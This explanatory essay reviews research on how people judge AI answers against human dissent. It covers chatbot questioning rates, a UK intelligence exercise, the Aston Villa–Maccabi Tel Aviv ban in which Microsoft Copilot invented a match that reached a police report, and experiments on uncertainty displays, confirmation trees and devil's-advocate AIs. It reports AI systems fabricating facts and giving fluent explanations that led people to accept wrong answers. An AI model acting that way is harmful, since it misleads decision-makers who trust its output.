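How much people question a chatbot depends more on the conversation than on the wording. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations with at least five usable replies and found that in the most sceptical tenth, users questioned more than 70% of answers. Such conversations made up 14% of those about technical help and 5% of those about writing. Users who had just questioned one answer were 25 percentage points more likely to question the next. Almost all of that difference disappeared when the researchers compared replies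 within the same conversation, so it mostly reflects the person and the task. One likely reason for the difference between topics is that faulty code fails as soon as somebody runs it, whereas the warehouse manager can't tell that a forecast is wrong until the border closes or stays open.

The logs also don't record what people believed or did. A user whose reply counts as accepting may have phoned an expert first, and a user who asked "Are you sure?" may have believed the reply, though it came from the same system. The final answer in a conversation is never counted because no reply follows it, yet people often act on that answer. The researchers didn't know which answers were right, so they couldn't tell whether accepting 71% of them was too trusting, too suspicious or about right.

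### Senior officials and a notional machine

British officials in a simulated crisis were much more critical of a machine's findings than most chatbot users seem to be. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports a study for the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the UK government's senior decision-makers, and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials. In January 2024 they also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government discussed an invented crisis over the security of an election. The officials had to decide what to do with findings that supposedly came from an AI system.

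The officials examined these findings much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a system whose workings nobody could interpret, and they asked for confirmation from sources that people could follow. They trusted AI more to spot that something had happened than to explain why. They were willing to start an investigation based on the findings, but not to take high-stakes action on them alone.

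The officials' responses are good evidence that decision-makers don't simply defer to machines. A few asked how the system had performed before and how its makers had tested it, much as the West Point cadets cared more about how an adviser had been tested than about whether it was a machine. One felt they knew too little about AI to judge and "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

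Asking for a second source is sensible, but requiring a human expert to agree before acting on a machine's answer gives the expert a veto. In the original warehouse case this rule does no harm, because the stock should stay once the manager has discounted the machine's report. But suppose the machine is right 95% of the time and forecasts a closure, while the specialist is right 80% of the time and expects the crossing to stay open. If their evidence is independent and closure was as likely as not beforehand, the chance of closure is about 83%. The manager should then send the trucks, but would hold them back under this rule because the specialist disagrees.

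The exercise can't show whether the officials were too cautious, because the system and its findings were fictitious and had no record of accuracy. It also can't isolate the effect of the machine, because the researchers didn't show a second group the same findings under a human analyst's name. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials knew researchers were watching, and it is easier to ask hard questions in front of an audience than alone. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, and others dropped out of parts of it, so some of the group's scepticism may have come from a few people.

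The invented system was also a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, rather than a chatbot. Officials might treat a written report from a language model differently, because it comes with reasons, a structure and an authoritative tone. A busy analyst could give such text too much weight, or adopt its framing of the problem before considering others. If many analysts consult similar models, they may also drift towards the same mainstream interpretation. Because of this worry, some people in American intelligence called in 2026 for rules that require dissenting views and devil's advocacy. The argument is plausible and fits some of the experiments on fluent advice, but nobody making it has offered measurements of working analysts.

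Hughes and colleagues give a similar warning, with an example very close to the warehouse case. An early AI report predicts an imminent attack and later human analysis suggests a lower risk, but the first report still influences how decision-makers see the threat. They use this example to illustrate anchoring, the habit of relying too heavily on the first piece of information one receives, but did not observe it in the exercise.

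A minister might never read a model's original wording. Under the British system, analysts have to judge how reliable each source is and express the result in the standard terms of the Probability Yardstick. Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts reduce a model's technical measures to two, its accuracy and its past consistency, and combine them into a single rating that helps them choose a term. For example, a model's unqualified "will close" might reach the minister as "likely".

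Such a filter could remove a good deal of unearned confidence. It could also hide a disagreement, since a minister who reads "likely" can't tell whether all the sources agreed or whether a model's estimate was 95% and a specialist's was 35%. The filter works only if the analyst weighs the sources. An American analyst who copies a model's "likely" into an assessment gives the word the meaning set by Directive 203, even if the model's answers implied a different probability.

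Most of the people Hughes and colleagues consulted thought that final reports would usually need to mention only that analysts had used AI. Some decision-makers, however, have relied on reports that omitted even that.

### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without visiting supporters. The city council's safety advisory group, which brings together the police, the council and other bodies, had decided on 16 October to exclude them. It relied mainly on West Midlands Police, whose case rested heavily on disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

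On 24 October the group met again to reconsider, and the police gave it a longer written report. The chief inspector of constabulary listed eight inaccuracies in that report in a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). Four of them show how varied the errors were.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspection found |
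|---|---|
| Maccabi's last match in the UK was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently at the hands of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Between 500 and 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted Muslim and pro-Palestinian individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |

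The match against West Ham came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web. In January, Cooke traced only this error to AI. A month later, after seeing confidential evidence, MPs concluded in the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that Copilot was also the source of some of the main claims about Amsterdam, but they did not say exactly which ones. At least one error seems to have been human. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a match in Paris, and the force's chief constable later called the figure for Amsterdam a "professional assumption".

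The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared eight days later, but other AI material came earlier. On 9 October the chair of the advisory group told the police that their proposal had faced "challenge" and asked for a clearer rationale. The senior commander replied the next day with a letter that included claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. The officers who briefed the group on 16 October did not repeat the letter's errors, though Cooke points out that commanders would have had those errors in mind when deciding what to recommend.

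As far as the published dates show, the police already favoured a ban by the time Copilot gave them support for it. On 8 October, two days before sending the letter, the same commander had formally asked the group to review the attendance of away fans. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, had influenced the police assessment, and the MPs agreed. Officers may therefore have accepted Copilot's claims because they fitted the force's view, and might have accepted them from a hesitant source too.

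### The contrary advice

West Midlands Police had better information available. The mayor of Amsterdam and the Dutch justice inspectorate had both published accounts of the disorder that broadly agreed with what Dutch police later told the MPs. All three described some initial disorder by Maccabi fans, followed by violent and antisemitic attacks by some local people. West Midlands officers had reviewed official Dutch reports while planning, including the ones that contradicted the claim about the river.

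West Midlands Police had also spoken to Dutch commanders by video on 1 October. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer who took part wrote up his handwritten notes as an email and then disposed of them, so it is impossible to establish what the Dutch commanders said or how firmly they said it. They did say that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The Home Affairs Committee thought West Midlands Police had given this remark disproportionate weight. The Dutch police told the MPs that they had meant the disorder on both sides.

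A regional representative of the Community Security Trust, a charity that protects British Jews, warned the police that a ban would be badly received and would feel like an attack on the Jewish community. He also told them that he did not speak for Jewish people in Birmingham. The police didn't consult local Jewish representatives until after recommending the ban, so they hadn't heard from people who might have disputed their view of the fans.

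The case therefore differs from the warehouse manager's choice, because there is no sign that anyone compared a confident machine answer with a specialist's hedged one and chose the machine. The contrary evidence was mostly written down, fairly definite and already in the force's possession, but nobody checked it against the claims in the police report. Some of the material had also bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report.

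Nothing in the published record suggests that the members of the advisory group knew a machine was involved, so they couldn't have deferred to one. They read the claims as the work of senior police officers. When a person copies a machine's claim into a report under an institution's name, readers who don't know its source can't trust it more or less because it came from a machine.

### How the error came out

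The claims about Amsterdam were discredited after *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about them in November. The match was even easier to disprove, since anyone can look up a football result, but tracing its source took much longer. On 1 December the chief constable told the MPs that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. But someone else in the force told the inspectors that it was "an AI hallucination" from Copilot. The chief constable corrected his evidence on 12 January.

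The MPs found that nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence in January, and concluded that he had not intentionally misled them. But they criticised his lack of curiosity, because they had asked him directly about AI five weeks earlier. In a Commons statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the committee's spokesperson said that the force had not yet authorised the use of AI, and called it extraordinary that nobody had cross-checked the information. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a member of staff, though an investigation is not a finding of misconduct.

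These events show that a machine's false claim can get past several layers of senior people in a matter with national consequences, and that an organisation may not know afterwards where its own claim came from. They don't show how often this happens, because inquiries are held after scandals, and nobody investigates the assessments in which Copilot was right or an officer caught its mistake before anyone else saw it. They also don't show that a person would have done better, since the same report contained at least one apparently human error of the same kind.

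The errors that come to light are also unusually easy to check. Biswas and Lin mention *Mata v. Avianca*, the American lawsuit in which a federal court sanctioned lawyers in 2023 after they submitted court rulings that an AI had made up. A journalist can find out with a phone call whether a court ruling exists or a football match took place, but can't expose a misjudged probability that way, because no single outcome proves it wrong.

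## Designs that help a well-calibrated dissent get heard

West Midlands Police already held official Dutch reports that contradicted its own assessment, but nobody compared the two. Better tools and procedures might prevent some such failures. A chatbot could mark the least certain parts of its answer. An organisation could ask its experts for a judgment before they see the machine's, or give somebody the job of arguing against the favoured answer. Researchers have tested versions of all these ideas. Most change what people do, but fewer improve the decision, and one left dissenters feeling worse.

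### Marking where a machine is unsure

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of marking uncertainty in a model's answers, with 192 people and eight hard medical questions. Everyone read the same answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong, and could follow links or search the web before answering yes or no. One group saw no marks. A second saw a bar showing how unsure the model was of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the model's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty figure. The fourth saw red highlights on single words, darker where the model was less sure.

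| What the display marked | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Single words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Highlighting single words was meant as a warning, but it made people agree with the model more often. Agreement with right answers rose from 82.7% to 88.6%, and with wrong answers from 51.7% to 57.3%, so the benefit and the harm cancelled out. Perhaps a few red words make the rest of the text look safe. The highlights are also a poor measure of doubt about the facts, since a word may be highlighted only because a synonym would have done just as well.

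The bar and the diagram made people less sure of their own answers but no less likely to agree with the model. The diagram also reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened links on 31.8% of questions and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% for people who saw no marks. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the diagram felt like a check in itself. However, people with the diagram seem to have dropped mainly the web searches they didn't need. They searched on 33.9% of the wrong answers, about as often as the group without marks did overall, but on only 15.7% of the right ones.

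None of the displays made people more accurate. The model's figures were often overconfident, and the researchers deliberately left them uncorrected, as they might be in an ordinary product. They also calculated uncertainty differently for each display, so the displays differed in more than their level of detail. The participants had no medical training, so they could suspect an error without knowing the right answer. The warehouse manager, by contrast, could take such a suspicion to the specialist.

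### Giving readers the evidence

A system can help readers judge an answer for themselves instead of marking doubt. Irons and colleagues ran a fact-checking experiment with 162 participants. The participants' rates of acceptance and accuracy are enough to calculate how often they accepted right and wrong answers with each kind of supporting text.

| Supporting text | Seconds per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
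|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | about 91% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | about 84% | about 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | about 98% | about 60% |

Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 86%, and the differences could be due to chance, because only three answers in ten were wrong. If half had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 82% with the article or the paragraphs and 69% with the explanations. The explanations did the most harm on answers that summarised or listed several things. On simple facts, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate.

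The test put explanations at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer but prompted that AI to justify it. Explanations that gave the case for and against each answer might have hidden fewer errors. The effort of checking also seems to matter. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews ways of protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A specialist who wants a busy manager to check a claim should therefore make it possible to do so in a minute.

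### Asking people before they see the machine's answer

Both of those designs leave the manager to judge the machine's answer after reading it. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides the case.

In the warehouse case, the specialist would write down a 35% chance of closure before opening the machine's report, which forecasts a closure. Because the two disagree, the manager phones a second specialist, who is also right 65% of the time and has seen neither answer. If the second specialist expects the crossing to stay open, the tree's answer is "open" and the pooled chance of closure falls from 56% to 40%. If the second specialist expects a closure, the tree's answer is "closure", but the pooled chance rises only to 70%. Moving the stock pays only above 75%, so the manager should still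 leave it where it is. A vote identifies only the likelier outcome, so the manager should also collect probabilities when one mistake costs more than the other.

Over many forecasts, the tree can be right more often than any of its members, for example when a machine is right 70% of the time, two specialists are each right 65% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Route to a right answer | Working | Share of cases |
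|---|---|---|
| First specialist and machine both right | 0.65 × 0.70 | 45.5% |
| Machine wrong, both specialists right | 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.65 | 12.7% |
| First specialist wrong, machine and second specialist right | 0.35 × 0.70 × 0.65 | 15.9% |
| Total | | 74.1% |

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises one person who then decides. They used ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrests. They simulated the tree by taking answers that people had given without AI and calculating what each possible pair of people would have decided together with the AI.

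People who disagreed with an AI adviser switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. A specialist who switched at those rates would be right in 69.4% of cases, slightly less often than the machine alone. The tree's lead of 4.7 points in this example is close to the 4.45 points that Berger and colleagues found across their data. The tree did better in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. When the AI also explained its advice, the tree was still clearly more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons.

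The main drawback is that this design takes up a second person's time. The warehouse tree would need a second specialist in 44% of cases, compared with 20% to 49% of cases in the real data. It makes sense to save the best expert for this role. When the second person came from the most accurate third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for weak first judges and 5.6 points for strong ones. When the second person came from the least accurate third, the tree did one to three points worse than AI advice.

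The tree can also work against people who are right to disagree with the AI. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person backed the first only 47% of the time, presumably because cases that mislead a machine often mislead people too. By comparison, people who had the AI as an adviser kept their own right answer 80% of the time. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was usually right, so the tree overruled more wrong dissents than right ones. Someone who wants correct dissents to win may not want a tree, even if it improves the average decision. However, the 80% figure comes from people defending their own answers, and a manager may be less attached to somebody else's.

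If people and machines share errors, the calculation above slightly overstates the tree's accuracy. At the observed rates at which second judges sided with right and wrong AI answers, the warehouse tree would be right about 72% of the time. The tree also fails when the specialists know too little. If the machine is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, the specialists must be right more than about 60% of the time for the tree to beat following the machine. In one of the ten sets, people were barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, and showing them the AI's verdict and its accuracy worked about six points better than the tree.

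### Panels of machines

A second machine is cheaper than a second specialist. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had people each make 50 predictions about someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether one person would want to see another again after a speed date. After a first guess, participants saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Their final answers were more accurate with three advisers than with one on income (73.7% right, compared with 70.6%) and on dating, but not clearly on reoffending. Five advisers had no clear advantage over one on any task.

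People found unanimous panels hard to resist. The table shows how often people whose first answer was right kept it when at least two of the three AIs on a panel were wrong.

| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting machine thus gave people a good deal of protection, but it also made them less willing to accept good advice. On income, people whose first answer was wrong switched to the majority's correct answer 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 46% of the time when it was split. When five AIs split three to two, people ended up less confident and no more accurate than before they saw any advice.

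Unanimous panels deserved some extra weight because they were right more often than split ones. But the advisers had all learned from the same data, and three chatbots asked about the border may likewise repeat one news report. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that anyone can copy an AI many times to create an "artificial majority". Listing one specialist against three machines could make the problem worse, though the panels in this experiment included no human advisers.

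### Machines that argue the other side

A machine can also oppose the group. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three strangers a hiring task that no member could solve alone. Each of the three candidates had ten attributes. All members knew the same four, and each privately knew two more. In some groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it estimated that this would help. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate by arguing for another candidate. It was not told which candidate was best.

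All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of groups without the model and 56.5% of groups with it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. When it wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without the model.

Córdova and colleagues didn't test the three kinds of message separately, so the devil's advocate may have contributed a lot or nothing. Also, only unanimous choices counted as correct, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore have come from helping groups reach agreement, even though the tool was partly meant to slow it down. Still, the task has something in common with the warehouse, where a specialist with two contacts in the ministry has information that the manager and the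 machine lack. A prompt to share it could help more than a clever counterargument.

Dissenters may also have less power than the people they disagree with. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Participants believed that the seniors controlled the junior's pay. In one design, GPT-4o regularly posted its own counterarguments to the majority view. In the other, the junior could also send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

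The machine's own counterarguments raised juniors' satisfaction with the decision by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the machine relayed the juniors' objections instead, their satisfaction fell, and their sense that it was safe to disagree dropped by 1.4 points. Some had expected the machine to give their views more weight, then saw the seniors ignore it. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Group decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time.

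Each design had only twelve juniors, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The tasks also had no right answer, so nobody can tell whether the juniors should have won more often. Still, the result is a reason to avoid passing a dissent through a machine to make it safer or more polished. The experiments on labels suggest that visible credentials give an expert influence, and relaying the message hides them.

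A machine that always objects will also object to good answers. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) reports an experiment comparing an AI that recommended an answer with one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but made people reject more good advice, whether the AI's performance was high or low. If the warehouse machine is right 70% of the time, an automatic opponent will argue against a correct answer seven times out of ten. A specialist who objects only when the evidence points against the machine's answer should do better.

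### Making people think first

Designers can also make people stop and think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and doctors may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. It describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which asking people to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than the usual explanations did. Stricter versions improved decisions but were less pleasant to use.

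The most relevant version for the manager is writing down an answer before seeing the machine's. *AI Watchdog* concludes that measures like this reduce uncritical acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such measures failed, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forced reflection made the problem worse, and notes that doctors grow tired of alerts.

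Committing to an answer could also make the manager stubborn. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with a correct AI usually kept their own wrong answer. A manager who writes "40%" before reading anything may defend that figure against both the machine and the specialist. It might be safer to write down what evidence would settle the question instead, but that is conjecture.

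### Published records of past forecasts

A manager who knew how each source's past forecasts had turned out would have less need to rely on tone. An organisation could publish each source's number of forecasts, average stated confidence, share of forecasts that came true and Brier score. No published experiment seems to have tested whether showing decision-makers this record changes which sources they follow. The closest evidence is that feedback on accuracy reduces the influence of confident advisers who are wrong.

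A short record can expose a large exaggeration. Suppose a specialist claims 90% confidence in each of 20 forecasts and gets 13 right. If the 90% were accurate, a result that bad would happen only about once in 400 times. Smaller exaggerations take much longer to find. An evaluator would need about 150 forecasts, or about three years' work at one a week, to have a good chance of showing that someone who claims 75% confidence is right only 65% of the time.

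The record should also list disagreements between the specialist and the machine separately, since the warehouse specialist is right 65% of the time overall but only about 44% of the time when the two disagree. A manager who saw only the overall figure would side with the specialist too readily when asked which outcome was more likely. But a specialist who is wrong in most disagreements can still give the manager good reason to change the decision, as when a 44% chance that the crossing stays open is enough to keep the trucks at home.

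Managers might misread or ignore such a table. Forecasters can avoid this by building the record into the calculation, and Berger and colleagues mention several methods that weight judges by their past performance. These methods need a lot of past results, whereas the tree needs none.

### One dissent, rewritten

The warehouse specialist can apply some of this without new software. Suppose the original assessment reads:

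> Closure this week is unlikely but possible. Recent statements from the ministry are concerning, but similar tensions have not usually led to a closure. We will keep monitoring the situation.

With invented figures, a better version would be:

> There is about a 35% chance (range 25% to 45%) that the crossing will close to goods traffic before midnight on Sunday. I base this mainly on the ministry's record of carrying out nine of the 26 threats like this one that it has made in ten years. My estimate would rise to about 90% if the minister has signed a closure order and fall to about 15% if not. My contacts at the ministry can tell us today.

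The rewritten paragraph is no more confident than the original, but it is much more useful to the manager. Its range roughly reflects how much can be learned from 26 past cases. The specialist should state that this is about a 67% range, because a 95% range would run from about 20% to 55%. Even if the specialist's estimate were 55%, combining it with the machine's discounted 70% would give a 74% chance of closure, so the stock would stay where it is.

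The manager can also use the last figures to work out what the phone call is worth. They average out at 35% only if the specialist thinks there is about a 27% chance that the minister has signed the order. Without a call, a manager using only the specialist's figures would leave the stock in place, at an expected loss of about $35,000. If the call revealed a signed order, the manager could spend $75,000 on moving the stock instead of facing an expected loss of $90,000. Saving $15,000 in 27% of cases makes the call worth about $4,000.

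The evidence for the separate changes is uneven.

| Change | Support |
|---|---|
| A number instead of "unlikely but possible" | Experimental: readers understand it better, and advisers who give one seem to lose little by it |
| A range beside the number | Experimental: slightly more people follow the advice, whether it is good or bad |
| The main reason | Indirect: arguments changed far more minds than a bare assertion did, but they came from a machine |
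| An exact event and deadline | Conjecture, though nobody can score the forecast without them |
| Evidence that would change the estimate | Conjecture, though official British guidance asks for something similar |

Nobody seems to have tested a whole paragraph of this kind against a confident machine report.

### Keeping the format honest

A badly calibrated specialist could write an equally good paragraph. This objection is serious because the features that make a correct dissent persuasive often make a wrong one just as persuasive. In the fact-checking experiment, fluent explanations helped wrong answers more than right ones.

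A persuasive format, like a confident tone, does harm when it favours the side that is usually wrong. If it led managers to side with a dissenter in ten more disputes, and the dissenter was right in only 30% of them, managers would gain three correct answers and lose seven, a net loss of four.

Some checks would make this form harder to misuse. Somebody other than the author can look up the 26 threats, which is much easier than judging whether a tone of voice is justified. The manager can ask how likely the minister is to have signed the order. A specialist who answers "about half" has contradicted the 35%, since the figures would then average more than 50%. The machine's report should follow the same form, so that neither side gains an advantage from better layout. Its "will close" would become a 70% chance, with the main reason for that estimate and the evidence that would change it.

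The strongest check would probably be to print the author's record under the dissenting paragraph, for example "average stated confidence 65%, right 13 times out of 20; in disputes with the machine, right 4 times out of 9". Somebody else has to choose the questions, or a dissenter could build a good record on easy ones. The organisation must also log each forecast before the outcome is known and count the ones that authors later withdraw. It is conjecture that any of these checks would improve decisions. Printing records could also be unfair to newcomers, who would have to write "no record yet", while a machine can answer thousands of test questions in an afternoon.
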